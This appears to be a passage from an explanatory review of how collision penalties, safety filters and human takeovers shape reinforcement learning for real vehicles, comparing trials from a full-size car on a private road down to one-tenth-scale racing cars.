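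Filters and people can also block good behaviour. Wagener and colleagues prove that the possible loss in performance grows with the probability that the best policy would trigger an override. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly cautious filter could leave a car standing at the side of the road forever.

The agent also learns only the point at which the safeguard steps in, which may not be where the danger begins. According to *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), takeovers concentrate the data near the point of failure, where practice is especially useful. But a successful safeguard keeps all the data on the safe side of that point. If a filter always brakes 40 metres from an obstacle, the agent sees the car stop safely every time and cannot tell whether braking at 35 metres would also have worked.

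*Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests including the filter's safety margin in training, so the agent can learn how close it came to an override. The margin is only as accurate as the filter's model. If the model assumes better brakes than the car has, the filter will brake too late, and so will an agent that has learned from it.

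## What have trials on real vehicles shown?

Researchers have trained policies for real vehicles both on the vehicle itself and in a simulator beforehand. Training on the vehicle requires that crashes be few or do little damage. A simulator removes that limit, but a policy trained there may not work on the real vehicle. Very few researchers have compared one penalty with another using either method.

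### A car that learned on a private road

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) presents what it calls the first real car driven by a deep reinforcement learning agent. The car, a 500-kilogram electric two-seater, drove on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The agent received images from one camera, along with the car's speed and steering angle. Its reward was forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. There was no explicit penalty, so an agent that left its lane lost only the reward it would have earned by driving on.

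That loss was small because, with a discount factor of 0.9, driving at a steady speed forever was worth only ten times the reward for a single step. A parked car earned nothing, so even early in training, a car that the safety driver stopped after a few metres scored better than one that never moved.

The best agent trained for 11 episodes, which took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 metres. It then drove the full 250-metre road without the safety driver taking over. This agent used a second network that compressed each camera image into a short description. Without that network, the best agent trained for 35 episodes and 299 metres, and the safety driver still had to take over once. A car that simply drove straight ahead needed a takeover every 23 metres, so the road required steering. These are the best results for each type of agent, and a typical run may have gone worse.

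The safety driver's needs also limited exploration. Kendall and colleagues note that larger random movements take the car into more new situations, but small ones that soon die away are easier for the driver to anticipate. The driver could also cancel an episode that ended for a reason other than bad driving, such as another car needing the road. The system then restored the agent to its earlier state so that the episode did not affect what it learned.

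The researchers warn that takeovers become rarer as the agent improves, which leaves it less to learn from. An agent rewarded this way might also avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across traffic.

In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) get more information from each takeover by using it to teach the agent what to do as well as what to avoid. Their agent learned on an unmanned ground vehicle without any ordinary reward. When a person overrides the agent, the algorithm moves the estimated value of the agent's action towards −1 and that of the person's action towards +1. Later updates spread these values to situations in which nobody intervened.

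*Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) describes a ground vehicle that starts with 24 human demonstrations of passing an obstacle, 12 on each side. The researchers then block one of the two routes and let the vehicle continue learning while a safety layer checks each path it proposes. Both projects start with human driving knowledge, so the vehicles don't have to learn everything from a penalty.

### Small cars that crashed a hundred times

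A one-tenth-scale car can survive many crashes. In *FastRLAP*, Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023) let such a car practise without human help, using camera images, after a person had driven one slow lap to show it the course. The system that interpreted the images had already been trained on recordings from a different robot. After a collision, or if the car got stuck, a simple program chose a random steering angle and reversed the car a short distance.

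The reward at each step was the car's speed towards the next checkpoint, in metres per second. A collision subtracted 0.2 times the sideways acceleration, and getting stuck subtracted 10 points. An impact with a sideways acceleration of 20 metres per second squared would subtract 4 points, slightly more than the 3.5 the car could earn in a tenth of a second at its indoor speed limit. The car could easily lose more reward from the time spent reversing than from the penalty.

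| Indoor course | Collisions during training | First lap | Best lap | Human expert's lap | Collisions per lap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m loop | 82 | 114 s | 32.7 s | 25 s | 0 |
| 120 m loop, slippery floor | 135 | 225 s | 44.2 s | 43 s | 3 |
| Small course with tight bends | 126 | 117 s | 10.9 s | 7 s | 0 |

The last column gives the median of the final five laps. The expert watched the car from outside. A person who saw only the car's camera view had a best lap of 11.1 seconds on the small course, slightly slower than the agent. The car usually learned to drive fast within 20 minutes.

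The slow demonstration lap prevented many crashes. On the small course, a car trained without it had 206 collisions, or about 23 per completed lap, and its best lap took 16.0 seconds. The full system had 2.7 collisions per completed lap. Both cars had the same penalties, so the difference came from giving the agent an example of successful driving.

Stachowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their system avoids collisions only because collisions interfere with the task. They expect a larger vehicle to need special handling of unfamiliar situations because it could seriously damage itself. The later RACER system is one attempt to provide this, using a rising speed limit and cautious value estimates.

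### Faster cars that could not choose to park

In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) give a car of the same size a conventional racing controller and let the agent add small corrections to the controller's commands. After 20 minutes of training, the car lapped up to 11.5% faster than the best conventional controller and exceeded 6.5 metres per second. An agent without the conventional controller needed about three times as much training and was still slightly slower.

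The agent received a reward for progress and a penalty when the car left the track or pointed too far from the planned route. In either case, the conventional controller took over and steered the car back. The permitted angle grew after each successful lap and shrank whenever the car left the track, so the agent had more freedom as it improved.

After each failure, the algorithm also reduced the rewards for the steps leading up to it. Suppose the penalty is 8 points and the adjustment covers four steps. The last step loses another 8 points, and the three before it lose 6, 4 and 2, so the agent loses 28 points in total instead of 8. This penalizes earlier actions too, but it also makes the total penalty 3.5 times as large, so any benefit could come from either change.

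Checking the car's angle did not catch every danger. In *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026) point out that a car sliding out of a corner can stay parallel to the planned route until it hits the barrier. They replaced the automatic check with a person holding down a button. Releasing the button stopped the car and subtracted 10 points from its reward, while a collision subtracted 16. At 5 metres per second, the car earned 10 points per step, with 20 steps per second, so a collision cancelled out less than a tenth of a second's reward.

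The agent trained on four tracks and then for 15 minutes on a fifth, where the floor had 30% to 39% less grip. Over three training runs, its average lap took 10.44 seconds, compared with 10.97 and 11.50 for two conventional controllers. An agent that trained only on the fifth track, for about 50 minutes, averaged 10.62 seconds. After the first few minutes, the person had to step in only occasionally, but the researchers do not give a count.

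These cars had little opportunity to become idle. Siegert and colleagues did not let the agent choose a speed below 0.5 metres per second, a limit they call crucial for fast early learning. Stachowicz and colleagues set the same minimum. The agent that Hildisch and colleagues trained could reduce the conventional controller's speed by at most 0.5 metres per second. A minimum speed removes the idle policy whatever the penalty is, which works well on a closed track, but a car on a public road has to be able to stop.

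### A hidden penalty for crashing

When a crash ends an episode, the agent loses the reward it could have earned afterward. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) call this loss a hidden collision penalty in *ReBound*. They trained a one-tenth-scale car, and after each crash a conventional controller drove it away from the wall. The car was usually driving again within about two seconds, yet standard algorithms estimate its future reward as though a crash ended all driving.

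In their reward function, a car moving at a steady 2 metres per second earns 0.2 points per step, and a collision at that speed subtracts 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, continuing to drive is worth about 20 points. If a crash ends the episode, the agent loses about 22 points. If the agent resumes driving after 38 steps, the average recovery time in one of their simulations, it keeps 68% of the 20 points and loses only about 8. If the algorithm ignores the recovery time, the agent loses little more than the 2-point penalty.

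ReBound counts the time lost in recovery. It also uses reward centring, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward to make long-term values easier to learn. The table shows how often each simulated agent crashed in tests of up to 500 steps, over five training runs.

| How the algorithm treats a crash | Lab track | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery takes no time | 100% | 100% | 100% |
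| Episode ends | 70% | 87% | 73% |
| Recovery time counts | 50% | 97% | 93% |
| Episode ends, with reward centring | 23% | 73% | 63% |
| Recovery time counts, with reward centring (ReBound) | 3% | 30% | 33% |

The agents in the first row drove too aggressively, as the theory predicts when a penalty is too small. Counting the recovery time made the penalty for crashing more accurate, but without reward centring it reduced crashes on one course and increased them on the other two. With reward centring alone, the car was slow on the lab track, averaging 0.59 metres per second.

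ReBound may also have worked better because its values were easier to learn. When a crash ended the episode, the true value fell almost to zero just before impact, and the network did not reproduce that sharp drop. When driving resumed after a crash, the value fell by only about a third. A larger effective penalty can therefore lead to more crashes if the network cannot represent it accurately.

On a real indoor track, the ReBound car averaged 2.00 metres per second, compared with 1.36 for the car trained with the standard method. It also did better in tests that ended at the first collision, so the recovery controller does not fully explain its advantage. Of these on-vehicle trials, this one comes closest to varying a collision penalty. But Honda and colleagues trained only one agent per method on the real track, and ReBound also added reward centring, so the result does not isolate the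 effect of the hidden penalty.

### From a simulator to full-size vehicles

Sivashangaran and colleagues trained a racing agent only in a simulator, and it then drove a small real car. However, such transfers often fail. None of the policies that Siegert and colleagues trained in a simulator worked on their real car, even though they had fitted a tyre model to measurements from it.

In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to drive on rough ground in a deliberately simple simulator. The simulator's maps mark each patch of ground as drivable, partly drivable or blocked. On the real vehicle, a separate network turns camera and laser measurements into the same kind of map.

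The policy drives a virtual vehicle in a simulator that runs on board the real one, and a conventional controller makes the real vehicle follow the virtual one. This avoids directly applying commands learned on a simple model to a real vehicle, which responds with delays and friction.

The main term of the reward is progress along the route, as in the work of Jaeger and colleagues. The agent loses points at each step for harsh acceleration, rapid steering or exceeding a safe speed, which depends on the bend, the distance to obstacles and the type of ground. A collision or straying more than 25 metres from the route ends the episode with a further penalty. Standing still before reaching the goal also ends the episode, but with no reward or penalty.

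An untrained agent could therefore avoid losing points by stopping, like the novice in the trip example. To prevent this, the researchers started with smaller penalties for collisions, unsafe speed and rough driving, and raised them steadily over the first 2% of training. During this period, they also accepted a less precise stop at the goal. They credit the gradual increase in penalties with encouraging exploration and keeping the agent from learning to stand still.

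Training used a billion samples and took about 68 hours on one graphics processor. The penalties reached full strength after 20 million samples, or roughly 80 minutes, and stayed there for the remaining 98% of training.

The researchers then tested the policy on two vehicles weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes. Each attempted three laps of a 3-kilometre course with trees, containers, barriers, hairpin bends and tall grass. The vehicles drove 17.3 kilometres in total without human intervention and reached 33.6 km/h. On its last lap, in rain and fading light, the second vehicle stopped at a narrow gap it had driven through on the previous lap. The map built from its sensors now showed the gap as too narrow.

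This stop did not count as an intervention, because nobody had to take the controls. A run of 17.3 kilometres with no interventions is still statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about one every 6 kilometres. The course also had no moving traffic, which Steinecker and colleagues leave for future work.

### Did the penalty ramp make the difference?

The trial does not show whether the vehicles needed the ramp. Steinecker and colleagues ran two comparisons, and neither removed it.

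In the first experiment, the researchers gave both vehicles identical maps instead of maps from their own sensors. The average difference in speed between the vehicles fell from 0.32 to 0.15 metres per second, so differences in what the vehicles perceived had caused much of the gap. In the second, they sent the policy's commands straight to the vehicle, without using the virtual vehicle. The vehicle sometimes swerved from side to side, and on one run it missed the first bend and stopped in front of an obstacle. The reward function was the same with and without the virtual vehicle, so the change in the method of control caused the policy to fail.

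Other features of the training could have kept the agent from standing still. It started episodes at randomly varied speeds and positions, which gave it experience of moving even when it would not have chosen to. Its reward did not discount later progress, so reaching a distant goal kept its full value.

The ramp is still a reasonable precaution. It serves the same purpose as the schedules used for legged robots that otherwise tended to stand still, and it takes little of the training time. The researchers could test whether it was necessary by training several more agents in the simulator with full penalties from the start. Each agent would take about 68 hours to train on the same processor, and no vehicle would be at risk.

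### Collision penalties in company research

Companies that develop self-driving vehicles also publish work on collision penalties. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CorrectionPlanner*, include researchers at the Chinese carmaker XPENG. Their planner first learns to imitate human drivers and then improves through reinforcement learning in a simulated world. Its reward for a trip is

progress, if there is no collision; −1, if there is a collision

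The progress score compares the planner's progress with a human driver's and is capped at 1. In the trip example's terms, C is 1, so driving scores better than waiting if the chance of a crash is below 50%. For a planner that already imitates human drivers, the chance should start well below that. Training also penalises the planner for departing too far from the policy it learned by imitation, which further discourages stopping.

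Guo and colleagues included progress in the reward because a planner might otherwise avoid collisions by moving very slowly. They report that their planner had a collision rate more than 20% lower than other learned planners in the Waymax simulator, but they did not test it on a vehicle. The reward is very lenient by Knox and colleagues' test, because driving earns more reward than waiting as long as the car covers more than 1.5 trip lengths per crash.

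*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) was written partly by researchers at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries. The team trains a teacher policy with random reward weights, including the weight on collisions, much as Gigaflow does. A second policy, which drives from camera images, then learns to copy the teacher's planned path in situations that the second policy's own driving has led to.

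Only the teacher policy learns from collision penalties. The second policy learns from a target path at every step, so a large penalty cannot directly reduce its exploration, although it can still copy an overly cautious teacher. Rowe and colleagues tested this second policy on driving benchmarks, not on a lorry. Neither paper establishes what reward the companies use for vehicles on the road.

### The trials side by side

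The table includes the main trials in which a learned policy drove a real vehicle.

| Trial | Where the agent learned | Penalty for a crash or takeover | Crashes or interventions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues | Private road | Episode ended | No takeovers in the final test | Drove 250 m at up to 10 km/h |
| Stachowicz and colleagues | Indoor and outdoor courses | 0.2 × sideways acceleration; 10 for getting stuck | 82 to 135 collisions per indoor course | Near-expert laps on some courses |
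| Hildisch and colleagues | Race track | Penalty spread over earlier steps | Conventional controller recovered the car | Laps up to 11.5% faster than the best conventional controller |
| Siegert and colleagues | Five race tracks | 16 for a collision; 10 for an operator stop | Occasional stops after the first few minutes | 10.44 s laps, against 10.97 s for the better conventional controller |
| Honda and colleagues | Indoor track | Penalty grew with speed; recovery time counted | Conventional controller recovered the car | 2.00 m/s, against 1.36 m/s with the standard method |
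| Sivashangaran and colleagues | Simulator | Episode ended | 15,747 collisions, all simulated | Faster than a human driver on three small tracks |
| Steinecker and colleagues | Simulator | Penalties ramped up over the first 2% of training | No interventions in 17.3 km; one unplanned stop | Up to 33.6 km/h on full-size vehicles |

The trials show that a real vehicle can learn with a small explicit penalty, or with none, when a person or another safeguard limits the damage. They do not show that small penalties work better than large ones. The vehicles, speeds, algorithms and safeguards also differed, so comparing rows of the table cannot isolate the effect of the penalty. Several designers also prevented the vehicle from standing still, the failure that a large penalty would be most likely to cause.

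Experiments with small cars could directly test the effect of penalty size. An agent like the one Siegert and colleagues trained from scratch needs about 50 minutes on the track. Five penalty sizes with five training runs each would take about 21 hours of driving, plus time for repairs and charging. The experimenters would have to let the agent stop the car, keep everything except the penalty size the same, and record every crash as well as the final lap time.
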